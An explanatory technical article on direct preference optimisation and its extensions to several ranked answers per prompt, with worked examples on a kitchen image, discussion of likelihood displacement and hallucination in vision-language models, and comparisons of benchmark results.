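# Training vision-language models on several preferences per prompt: multi-pair and ranking extensions of direct preference optimisation

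## How direct preference optimisation learns from one pair of answers

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs and to answer questions about charts and scanned documents. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a small network called the projector maps those vectors into the space where a language model represents words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

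In this field, a hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. For example, a model describing a photograph of a kitchen may mention a sink that isn't there. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes most hallucinations to an imbalance in how the models are built, in which the language model dominates the vision encoder. Words that often occur together in training text, such as "kitchen" and "sink", can then override what the picture contains.

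Developers first train a vision-language model (VLM) on very large collections of text and images, then adjust it in a stage called post-training. This stage includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers without showing it bad ones. Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, recommend it for cases where correctness is hard to define but people can say which answer they prefer. Human comparisons are expensive, though. One project in their survey took 58 annotators and domain experts two months.

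The established way to use such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works, but it requires several models, and training is often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Researchers have since extended their method, DPO, to several answers per prompt.

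### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with the same goal as RLHF. Let $x$ be the prompt (for a VLM, the question plus the image), $y$ an answer, and $r(x,y)$ a reward, meaning a number for how good the answer is. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The goal is a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

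The second term penalises the model for differing from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the model being trained, of the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model would move towards answers for which nobody has checked that the reward is accurate.

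This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by a normaliser $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. It is the best because the goal equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, and a language model has too many possible answers for anyone to compute it.

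Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the answer's score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The score is zero when the answer is as likely as it was under the reference model, and positive when it has become more likely.

Now the comparisons come in. The Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for paired comparisons, makes the probability that one item beats another depend only on the difference in their rewards:

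$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. When the expression for the reward goes into this formula, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. It cancels because both answers reply to the same prompt about the same image, a condition that fails once the images differ. The uncomputable part is gone. What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum and to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising

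$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad s = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Each training step uses four probabilities, one for each answer under the model being trained and under the frozen reference model. In the original experiments, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters and no images, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the best setting of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. The formula changes very little for VLMs, with all four probabilities conditioned on the image as well as the prompt.

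### A kitchen without a sink

Suppose the image is a photograph of a kitchen with no sink in view, and the question is "Is there a sink in this picture?" The preferred answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Yes". The reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.30, "Yes" 0.60, and all other answers a combined 0.10. We use $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, and natural logarithms. The table shows the loss at the start of training and at two hypothetical end points.

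| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" (preferred) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Probability of "Yes" (rejected) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Probability of anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Score of "No" | 0 | 0.069 | −0.069 |
| Score of "Yes" | 0 | −0.069 | −0.300 |
| Score gap | 0 | 0.139 | 0.230 |
| Bradley-Terry probability that "No" wins | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.557 |
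| Loss | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.585 |

At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, so for every pair both scores are zero and the loss is $\log 2$. In outcome A, the result a developer would hope for, the probability of "No" has doubled, which makes its score $0.1 \times \log 2 = 0.069$, and the probability of "Yes" has halved.

Outcome B has a lower loss but is a worse model. It gives the right answer, "No", half as often as the starting model did, and 82% of the time it writes something it was not trained to write. The loss is lower because the probability of "Yes" has fallen by a factor of twenty and that of "No" only by a factor of two, which widens the gap between them.

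The example also shows that a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it began before the loss flattens out. For the Bradley-Terry probability to reach 0.9 at $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of "No" against "Yes" would have to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. That is far too large a change for a one-word answer, but spread over a 200-token description it is about 0.11 in log-probability per token, which is ordinary.

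### Why one pair became the standard

The derivation uses pairs because the Bradley-Terry model is defined for pairs, and existing data reinforced the choice. Rafailov and colleagues ran one of their main experiments on 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending with two answers and a label for the one a human preferred. Using pairs also limits computation. Each additional answer needs one pass through the model being trained and another through the reference model, so four answers take about twice as much computation as two, although a developer can run the reference model once and store its output.

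Labellers for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that made RLHF well known, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A single comparison of two answers is probably easier, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives speed as the reason for ranking. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The developers trained the reward model on all the pairs from a prompt together, with one forward pass per answer. When they instead shuffled the pairs separately into the data, the reward model overfitted within one pass over the dataset, because the same answer appeared in many separate updates.

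DPO conventionally uses one pair per prompt, but it doesn't have to. Rafailov and colleagues include a version for whole rankings in their appendix. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when the ranking has two answers.

### The loss fixes only the gap

Outcome B was possible because of what the DPO loss leaves open, and the gradient makes this explicit:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

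The bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with equal weight. The factor in front is the probability the model gives to the rejected answer being the better one. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two answers widens, so pairs the model has already learned contribute very little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor can make a language model degenerate.

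Both the loss and the factor depend on the two answers only through the difference of their scores. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number, however small, leaves the loss unchanged. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two models can therefore improve equally on the same preferences while moving probability to quite different answers.

The preferred answer can become less likely during training, even though one half of the bracket pushes its probability up, because the same network computes the probabilities of both answers. An adjustment that makes one text less likely tends to make similar texts less likely, and the two answers in a pair are often very similar.

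The log-probability of the preferred answers can fall a long way during DPO training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, trained on 100 pairs. Over 1,000 passes through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The gap between them, which DPO is designed to widen, grew from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far more than would be used in practice, but the average for the preferred answers had already fallen by 33 by pass 100.

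Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues pointed out early, in *Smaug* (2024), that DPO can lower the likelihood of the preferred answer. They blamed pairs whose answers differ by only a few words, such as two versions of a calculation, one with a wrong digit. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a term to the loss that discourages a fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists *Smaug* among several papers that found DPO making models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few answers are correct in these tasks, so probability taken from the preferred answer is likely to move to wrong ones.

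Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the effect its usual name, likelihood displacement, and studied which answers become more likely instead. They used a simple setting with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the largest fall in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They explain that the update moves the model along the difference between the vectors that represent "No" and "Never". Because those vectors are similar, the subtraction removes much of the "No" vector, and the remainder can point in a very different direction.

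The same thing happened at a more realistic scale when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and the lost probability shifted to compliant answers.

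Their results also count against part of the *Smaug* account. They sorted training pairs by several measures of similarity and trained on sets of 512 pairs from different points in each ordering. Edit distance, the word-level measure that *Smaug* proposed, did not predict which pairs caused displacement. A measure built from the model's internal vectors ranked the sets in exactly the order of how much displacement they caused. It takes the inner product of the two answers' summed vectors and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Training on the pairs with the lowest values made the preferred answers more likely. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest values, after a correction for length, raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised term to the loss did.

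*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument for a stronger claim, that the fall is unavoidable. According to this argument, the expected drop in the preferred answer's log-probability equals a KL divergence, which is never negative. The equality holds for answers drawn from the reference model, which is roughly the situation when developers have just fine-tuned that model on the preferred answers. It cannot hold for every dataset, because Razin and colleagues found subsets where the log-probability of the preferred answers rose.

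Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of displacement in the loss itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, they prove that the DPO loss is the same whether the KL penalty, which limits drift from the starting model, covers all possible answers or only those in the dataset. The narrower penalty is smallest when the probability of each answer in the dataset is $1/e$, or about 37%, of its starting value. If some answer outside the dataset earns at least as high a reward as those in it, which is nearly always the case, the optimum puts every answer in the dataset at or below that level. They replace the KL penalty with one that is smallest at the starting probability, and report less displacement with competitive quality.

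*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing normaliser more directly by adding a length-adjusted penalty whenever the combined probability of the two answers changes. In the kitchen example, outcome A would incur no penalty, since "Yes" and "No" still have a combined probability of 0.90, while outcome B would incur a large one, since their combined probability is 0.18. The paper also offers an explanation of why DPO improves text while making good answers less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token with the largest drop in an answer typically fell by around 10. A few outlier tokens account for a large part of the drop in an answer's log-probability, and the other tokens' log-probabilities hardly change.

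In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the model lost ability on tasks outside the training data even though an added supervised term kept the preferred answers' scores almost exactly where they started, between −0.072 and +0.052. The rejected answers' scores fell to −14.2.

For VLMs, the most direct evidence comes from *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that preferred and rejected descriptions of an image share many correct words, so penalising the rejected description also weakens the model's grounding in the image. The paper tests this on two sizes of InternVL3, an open VLM that had been through SFT only. After plain DPO, the 14-billion-parameter version dropped from 88.48 to 86.89 on POPE, a test of whether models report absent objects. ACPO's own method pushes the rejected answer down less once the gap between the two answers is wide enough. It scored 89.22, with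 a gap about the same size as plain DPO's.

This evidence is limited in two ways. First, under plain DPO the preferred answers' average score rose early, then fell back to about +2. A positive score means those answers were still more likely than under the starting model, so the run lost part of its gain but did not show displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, which requires falling below the starting point. Second, the 320,000 training pairs are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Plain DPO also had some benefit, raising the same model's score on an instruction-following test from 0.480 to 0.500.

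### Learning the pairs without looking at the picture

A second criticism of DPO on images would hold even if likelihoods never fell. All four probabilities are conditioned on the image, but nothing in the loss requires the gap to depend on it. If the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be longer or to name more objects, the model can widen the gap by writing shorter, less detailed text whatever the picture shows. In the kitchen example, it could lean towards "No" on every question of the form "Is there a…?" *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) states that preferences between answers cannot guarantee that a VLM reads the image accurately.

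Yang and colleagues show how strongly language patterns can influence a VLM's description of a picture. They used an object detector to find and mask an object in a photograph, then asked a VLM for ten descriptions of the altered picture. They kept the picture if at least five descriptions still mentioned the missing object. About 800 images caused this error in every model they tried, all from the Qwen-VL and LLaVA families. Because they selected images for causing the error, the collection shows that it occurs across different models, but not how often it occurs on ordinary photographs.

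Machine-generated data may make shortcuts easier for a model to find. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, studied 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors. Across three random seeds, DPO learned the easy pairs, where the two answers differ plainly, much faster than the hard ones. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated less after training but also lost some general ability. Their method reweights the pairs by difficulty, which slows learning on the easy ones.

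Yang and colleagues change the data instead. The two answers in each of their pairs begin with the same text and diverge at a single sentence, which mentions an invented object in the rejected answer. The shared opening adds nothing to the gap, so differences in length or style across a whole description have less influence on it. mDPO (2024) keeps the answer fixed and compares images.

None of this measures the shortcut directly. A direct test would be to run DPO on the same pairs with the images blanked out and see how much of the improvement remains. If most of it did, the model would be learning about text from the pairs.

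### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the numbers in this field come from a few tests. Some of these use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

- MMHal-Bench: a model judge grades answers to 96 open-ended questions about images for hallucination.
- Object HalBench: the model describes images, and the CHAIR measure gives the share of objects it mentions that are not there, so lower is better.
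- AMBER: free descriptions plus yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and their relations, with no model judge.
- POPE: yes/no questions about whether a particular object is in the picture.
- HallusionBench: questions about charts, optical illusions and edited images, which separate reliance on prior knowledge from misreading the picture.
- MME: yes/no questions about general perception and reasoning, from counting objects to reading code.
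- WildVision: a model judge compares answers to real users' questions about images with those of a fixed rival model.

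## Objectives that rank several answers to the same prompt

DPO compares one pair of answers per prompt, but a prompt often comes with more than two. Sampling extra answers from a model takes little compute, but most DPO pipelines train only on the best and worst answers and discard the rest, as Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Preference Optimization*.

Researchers have proposed four main ways to use the discarded answers: comparing all pairs, comparing one answer with the rest, modelling the whole ranking, and comparing sets of good answers with sets of bad ones. All four use DPO's scores, and nearly all reduce to DPO when there are only two answers. They differ considerably in how they raise or lower each answer's score, and most of their failures come from that.

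### Four descriptions of one kitchen

Suppose the prompt asks for a description of the earlier photograph of a kitchen without a sink. Description A is accurate. B is accurate but leaves out the oven. C mentions a sink, and D mentions a sink and a dog. Partway through training, their scores, which include the factor $\beta$, are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score of 1 means the log-probability has risen by 10, or an average of 0.05 per token for a 200-token text.

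| What the loss compares | Loss when all scores are 0 | Loss at these scores | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B only (DPO) | 0.693 | 0.474 | +0.378 | −0.378 | 0 | 0 |
| All six pairs, averaged | 0.693 | 0.375 | +0.138 | +0.045 | −0.045 | −0.138 |
| A against B, C and D together | 1.386 | 0.787 | +0.545 | −0.276 | −0.167 | −0.102 |
| The full ranking | 3.178 | 1.942 | +0.545 | +0.218 | −0.097 | −0.665 |
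| A and B as a set against C and D | 0.693 | 0.313 | +0.167 | +0.102 | −0.167 | −0.102 |
| A and B, both required to beat C and D | 2.079 | 1.382 | +0.090 | +0.448 | −0.335 | −0.203 |

The push on an answer is the rate at which the loss falls as that answer's score rises. Training therefore raises the scores of answers with a positive push and lowers the scores of those with a negative push. For DPO, the size of the push is the factor in front of the gradient, here $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$.

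Comparing the size of the losses across rows means little. The full ranking has the largest loss mainly because its loss is already the largest when all answers score equally. Each of the 24 possible orders then has probability 1/24, so the loss is $\log 24 \approx 3.178$.

The pushes in every row add up to zero because these losses depend only on differences between scores. Like DPO, they therefore allow likelihood displacement.

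### Every pair at once

The most direct extension applies DPO to every pair and adds up the results:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_{i \text{ better than } j} \log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

$K$ answers give $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so with two answers there is one pair and the loss is DPO's. In the kitchen example, three pairs have a score gap of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474 each, two pairs have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313 each, and the pair A–D has a gap of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. The average over the six pairs is 0.375. D is the less preferred answer in all three of its pairs, so the loss pushes its score down the most.

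A developer can handle ties by leaving out any pair whose answers are equally good. But the sum treats the six comparisons as independent evidence, even though they all come from four answers. If the judge misread D, the error affects all three comparisons that include D.

The independence assumption also gives probability to impossible outcomes. For four answers with equal scores, there are 64 equally likely combinations of pair results, but only 24 form a consistent order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) criticise the summed pairs for this "spurious independence" in *Mult-DPO*, a paper on recommender systems.

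Two tests disagree about whether it hurts in practice. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) treated preference training as a ranking problem like those search engines solve. They sampled eight answers per prompt from T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, for summarisation and dialogue, and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare the answers with each other. Training on all the pairs beat training on one sampled pair at a time.

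Gupta and colleagues instead found that all-pairs DPO did worse than plain DPO. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions with four answers each, which GPT-4 had graded from 0 to 10. On AlpacaEval 2, a model judge compares answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed rival. After a correction for length, all-pairs DPO won 14.9% of these comparisons and plain DPO won 16.6% with Mistral-7B as the base model, while with Llama-3-8B they won 16.3% and 16.9%. The gap was larger on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, where all-pairs DPO scored 8.8 against 12.7 for plain DPO with Mistral, and 13.7 against 18.5 with Llama.

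One possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues ran DPO on a dataset of all the pairs, which seems similar to the set-up in which InstructGPT's reward model overfitted. The loss in *LiPO* instead uses all the answers to a prompt in one step.

The method that Liu, Qin and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, keeps the pairs but stops treating them equally. It multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\Delta_{ij} = |G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|, \qquad G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1,$$

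where $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1 and $\tau_i$ is the answer's current rank by the model's own scores. If the labels for A to D were 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the pair A–D would count about 10 times as much as A–B and about 41 times as much as C–D. Mistakes among the worst answers then matter very little.

LiPO-λ outperformed the DPO variants in the LiPO experiments and kept improving as the lists grew longer. The same reward model ranked the training answers and selected the best checkpoint of each run, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

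### One preferred answer against the rest

Softmax-DPO sets one preferred answer against all the rejected ones together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w}+\sum_{l} e^{s_l}} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{l} e^{s_l-s_w}\Big).$$

With a single rejected answer, this is the DPO loss. In the kitchen example, the exponentials of the four scores are 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.607, which add up to 5.974. A's share is 0.455, and the loss is $-\log 0.455 = 0.787$.

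*On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula from the Plackett-Luce model by adding up the probabilities of every ranking that puts the preferred answer first. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the other answers, so nobody has to rank them. This suits recommendation, where a language model reads a user's history and writes the title of the next item, because the data contain one item the user chose and many the user didn't.

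The downward push on each rejected answer equals its share of the total, so the highest-scoring rejected answer is pushed down hardest. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage because it concentrates training on the mistakes the model is most inclined to make. In the kitchen example it is a defect, because B, which is correct but incomplete, gets about half of the push, more than C, which invents a sink. The loss has no term that distinguishes a plausible mistake from a second good answer.

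The strength of this concentration depends on $\beta$. Chen and colleagues set it to 1, so a rejected answer gets 2.7 times the push of another if its log-probability has risen by one more unit. Gupta and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.01$, where the same ratio requires a difference of 100 units, so the rejected answers get almost equal pushes until their probabilities have changed a lot.

With three rejected items per prompt, Chen and colleagues got the following shares of correct first recommendations.

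| Dataset | DPO, one rejected item | DPO, three separate pairs | Softmax-DPO, three rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.648 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.526 |
| Goodreads (books) | 0.638 | 0.663 | 0.666 |

On Goodreads, most of the gain came from training on more rejected items, whatever the loss, while on MovieLens only the softmax loss helped. On LastFM, accuracy kept rising as the number of rejected items increased from one to 15. The scores of preferred items also rose higher and more steadily than under DPO, which the paper suggests might help against falling likelihoods.

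The results are weaker for open-ended chat. Gupta and colleagues trained models to prefer the best of the four UltraFeedback answers over the other three. Mistral's length-corrected win rate was 15.2%, below plain DPO's 16.6%, and Llama's was 17.3%, slightly above DPO's 16.9%. The three "rejected" answers were simply the ones with lower grades, and some were probably acceptable.

The loss seems to work better when the rejected answers are deliberately generated to be bad. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, trained models to follow instructions with many requirements. For each instruction, they generated three bad answers from altered versions of it, with half of the subjective requirements removed, all of them removed, or their meaning inverted. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, using three rejected answers instead of one raised strict accuracy from 76.3% to 79.4% for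 a Qwen model and from 76.5% to 80.1% for a Tulu model. These are single runs, and the three-answer version also saw three times as many bad examples. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same loss to models that handle images.

### The whole ranking

A full ranking contains more information than one winner. The Plackett-Luce model gives it a probability by choosing the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derive from it is

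$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}},$$

with the answers numbered from best to worst. *C2-DPO* (2025) spells out that this is a sum of $K-1$ softmax losses on shrinking lists. For two answers there is one step, and it is DPO.

In the kitchen example, the first step compares A with B, C and D and has a loss of 0.787. The second compares B with C and D, with a loss of 0.680, and the third compares C with D, with a loss of 0.474. The total loss is 1.942.

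Within each step, the highest-scoring loser gets the hardest push down, as in Softmax-DPO. Over the whole loss, though, D gets the hardest push down because it loses at every step, and its pushes of 0.102, 0.186 and 0.378 add up to 0.665. B loses the first step but wins the second, so its net push is upwards. This fixes Softmax-DPO's mistake with the incomplete description.

Using the full ranking makes the loss sensitive to mistakes at the bottom of the list. More than half of the push on D comes from the last step, where the judge decides which of two bad descriptions is worse. If the judge swaps C and D by mistake, the push on D changes from −0.665 to +0.335, so training makes the description with the invented dog more likely. Softmax-DPO and the set-based losses don't change, because they ignore that comparison.

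Judges probably often rank two poor answers in the wrong order, since the difference between them may be slight and few people care about it. Ties cause a related problem because the formula requires an order even when two answers are equally good. The training data must then contain an arbitrary order, which the model learns.

The loss also ignores how far apart the answers are in quality. Liu, Qin and colleagues give the example of two lists of answers, one with quality labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The loss treats both lists identically, although the second is close to a three-way tie.

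Another problem is that Plackett-Luce assumes Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of someone picking A over C do not depend on the other options. In a standard counterexample from economics, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise the same. The commuter should still drive about half the time, but under the axiom the car's share falls to a third.

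Answers sampled from one model are often near-copies. If the list contains A, B and one description with an invented sink, the first step pushes that description down by 0.186. If it contains three versions of that description, the total downward push on them is 0.407. The model therefore learns more about sinks just because the list contains near-duplicates. Softmax-DPO has the same problem. Removing near-duplicates before training would help.

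Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained on the full ranking in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, a month after the DPO paper. Their method, PRO, uses the same sequence of softmax steps, but it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. It also adds an SFT term on the best answer, so PRO is not quite the same as DPO even with two answers.

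They trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured the results with a different reward model from the one that had ranked the training answers:

| Training data | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| The original two answers | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Plus a third answer from Alpaca | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Plus a third answer from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO leads DPO by 2.6 points in the first row, where each prompt has only two answers, so that part of its advantage must come from its other changes. The last row supports the usual reading that PRO gains from longer rankings, but DPO is slightly ahead when the third answer comes from Alpaca, a weaker model. The source of the third answer mattered more than the loss, since adding ChatGPT's answers raised DPO's score by more than 11 points.

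Song and colleagues also noticed the problem with equal penalties. They multiply each rejected answer's score by the difference between the reward model's grades for the preferred answer and the rejected one, so that a near-tie has little effect. They report that this helps a lot without the SFT term but only a little with it.

Later work has combined PRO with LiPO's weights. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks programming answers by attributes such as votes and similarity to the question, without preference labels. It also directly compares pairwise DPO with its Plackett-Luce version. The Plackett-Luce version did better on PrefHit, the paper's own preference measure, by 0.257 to 0.250, and slightly worse on the other three measures. The two seem roughly tied, though the paper presents the result as a win for lists.

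### Sets with no order inside them

If the judge can only sort the answers into good and bad, a loss can use only those two groups. Gupta and colleagues call their version multi-preference optimisation (MPO). In work on VLMs, MPO can also mean mixed preference optimisation, a different method from the developers of InternVL that adds together a DPO loss on ordinary pairs, a loss that classifies single answers as good or bad, and an SFT loss.

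The set-level loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i\in P}e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in R}e^{s_j}},$$

where $P$ is the set of preferred answers and $R$ the set of rejected ones. With one answer in each it is DPO. It models a person who picks one answer from the pile, and gives the probability that the pick comes from the preferred set. With A and B preferred, that probability is $4.367/5.974 = 0.731$ and the loss is 0.313, the same as for a single DPO pair with a score gap of 1.

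Because picking any one preferred answer is enough, a single high-scoring one can keep the loss low for the whole set. The loss pushes up the preferred answers' scores in proportion to the exponentials of those scores, so A, which is already ahead, gets a larger push than B. If A's score rises to 3, B's falls to −1, and C and D are at 0, the loss is only 0.093, even though B now scores below C and D, the two descriptions with invented objects.

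Zhu and colleagues aim at the stricter condition that every preferred answer outranks every rejected one. Under Plackett-Luce, the exact probability of that is a sum over all possible orders of the preferred answers. Two preferred answers have two orders, but six have 720. They replace the sum with something simpler. Imagine drawing $k$ answers with replacement, each with probability equal to its softmax share, where $k$ is the number of preferred answers. The replacement is the probability of drawing each preferred answer exactly once, which gives the loss

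$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult}} = -\sum_{i\in P}s_i + k\log\sum_{j\in P\cup R}e^{s_j} - \log k!.$$

With one preferred answer, the loss of Zhu and colleagues reduces to Softmax-DPO, and with one rejected answer as well, it reduces to DPO. They prove that their loss is never below the exact one and exceeds it by at most $(k-1)\log(1+W_P/W_R)$, where $W_P$ and $W_R$ are the summed exponentials of the preferred and rejected scores. In the kitchen example, their loss is 1.382 and the exact loss is 0.906, a difference of 0.476, while the limit is 1.313.

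As the model improves, $W_R$ shrinks and the limit grows, so the approximation can get worse. The paper recommends using harder rejected answers, which keep $W_R$ large.

Mult-DPO does solve the problem of the neglected answer. In the lopsided case above, its loss rises from a starting value of 2.079 to 3.530, and it pushes B up strongly. It also pushes A down, because any preferred answer with more than a $1/k$ share of the total gets a negative push. The loss is lowest when all the preferred answers have the same score, so Mult-DPO in effect treats unordered preferred answers as tied. This is reasonable for two accurate descriptions, but less so if a threshold grouped an excellent answer with a passable one.

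Set-based objectives have better test results than the other three approaches, with some reservations. On the UltraFeedback data, where all-pairs DPO and one-against-three had given disappointing results, Gupta and colleagues report that their set-based objective reached length-corrected win rates of 18.4% for both Mistral and Llama, compared with 16.6% and 16.9% for DPO. A weighted version, which emphasises answers whose grades are far from the average for their prompt, reached 20.3% and 20.1%.

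The second comparison used the top two and bottom two of five answers per prompt, sampled from models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The win rate for Llama was 49.0%, against 40.3% with DPO, and for Mistral it was 28.2%, against 26.8% with DPO. The standard errors are around 1.4 points, so only the Llama result is clearly more than noise. The DPO figures also come from an earlier paper, so the two methods may differ in their training answers and grades as well as their loss.

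All the evidence for Mult-DPO comes from recommendation, where an answer is a short title. Zhu and colleagues used NDCG@5 to measure how well models ranked a full catalogue. The score is higher when the right items are nearer the top of the first five.

| Loss, with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (BigRec) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
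| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| Softmax-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| All preferred–rejected pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.0035, so Mult-DPO's lead over the all-pairs loss is solid on the Reddit data, where prompts have the largest number of preferred answers, but doubtful on Goodreads. Plain SFT is a strong baseline for the preference losses, since it beats DPO everywhere in this table and matches Mult-DPO on MovieLens.

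Two sets are still a coarse summary of a ranking. Zhu and colleagues extend their loss to several ordered groups. With a smaller model, using four rating levels instead of two raised NDCG@5 on MovieLens from 0.065 to 0.073. SMPRO, a method for VLMs, orders groups of answers with a sorting network. None of the comparisons above involves images, though researchers have tested lists against single pairs on ranked captions.

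### What each added answer costs

Running the network on the answers takes nearly all the compute for any of these losses. As with DPO, each answer needs one pass through the trained model and one through the reference model, unless the developer uses all-pairs DPO on separately stored pairs. That method runs an answer again for each pair it appears in, so four answers need 12 passes through each model and eight need 56.

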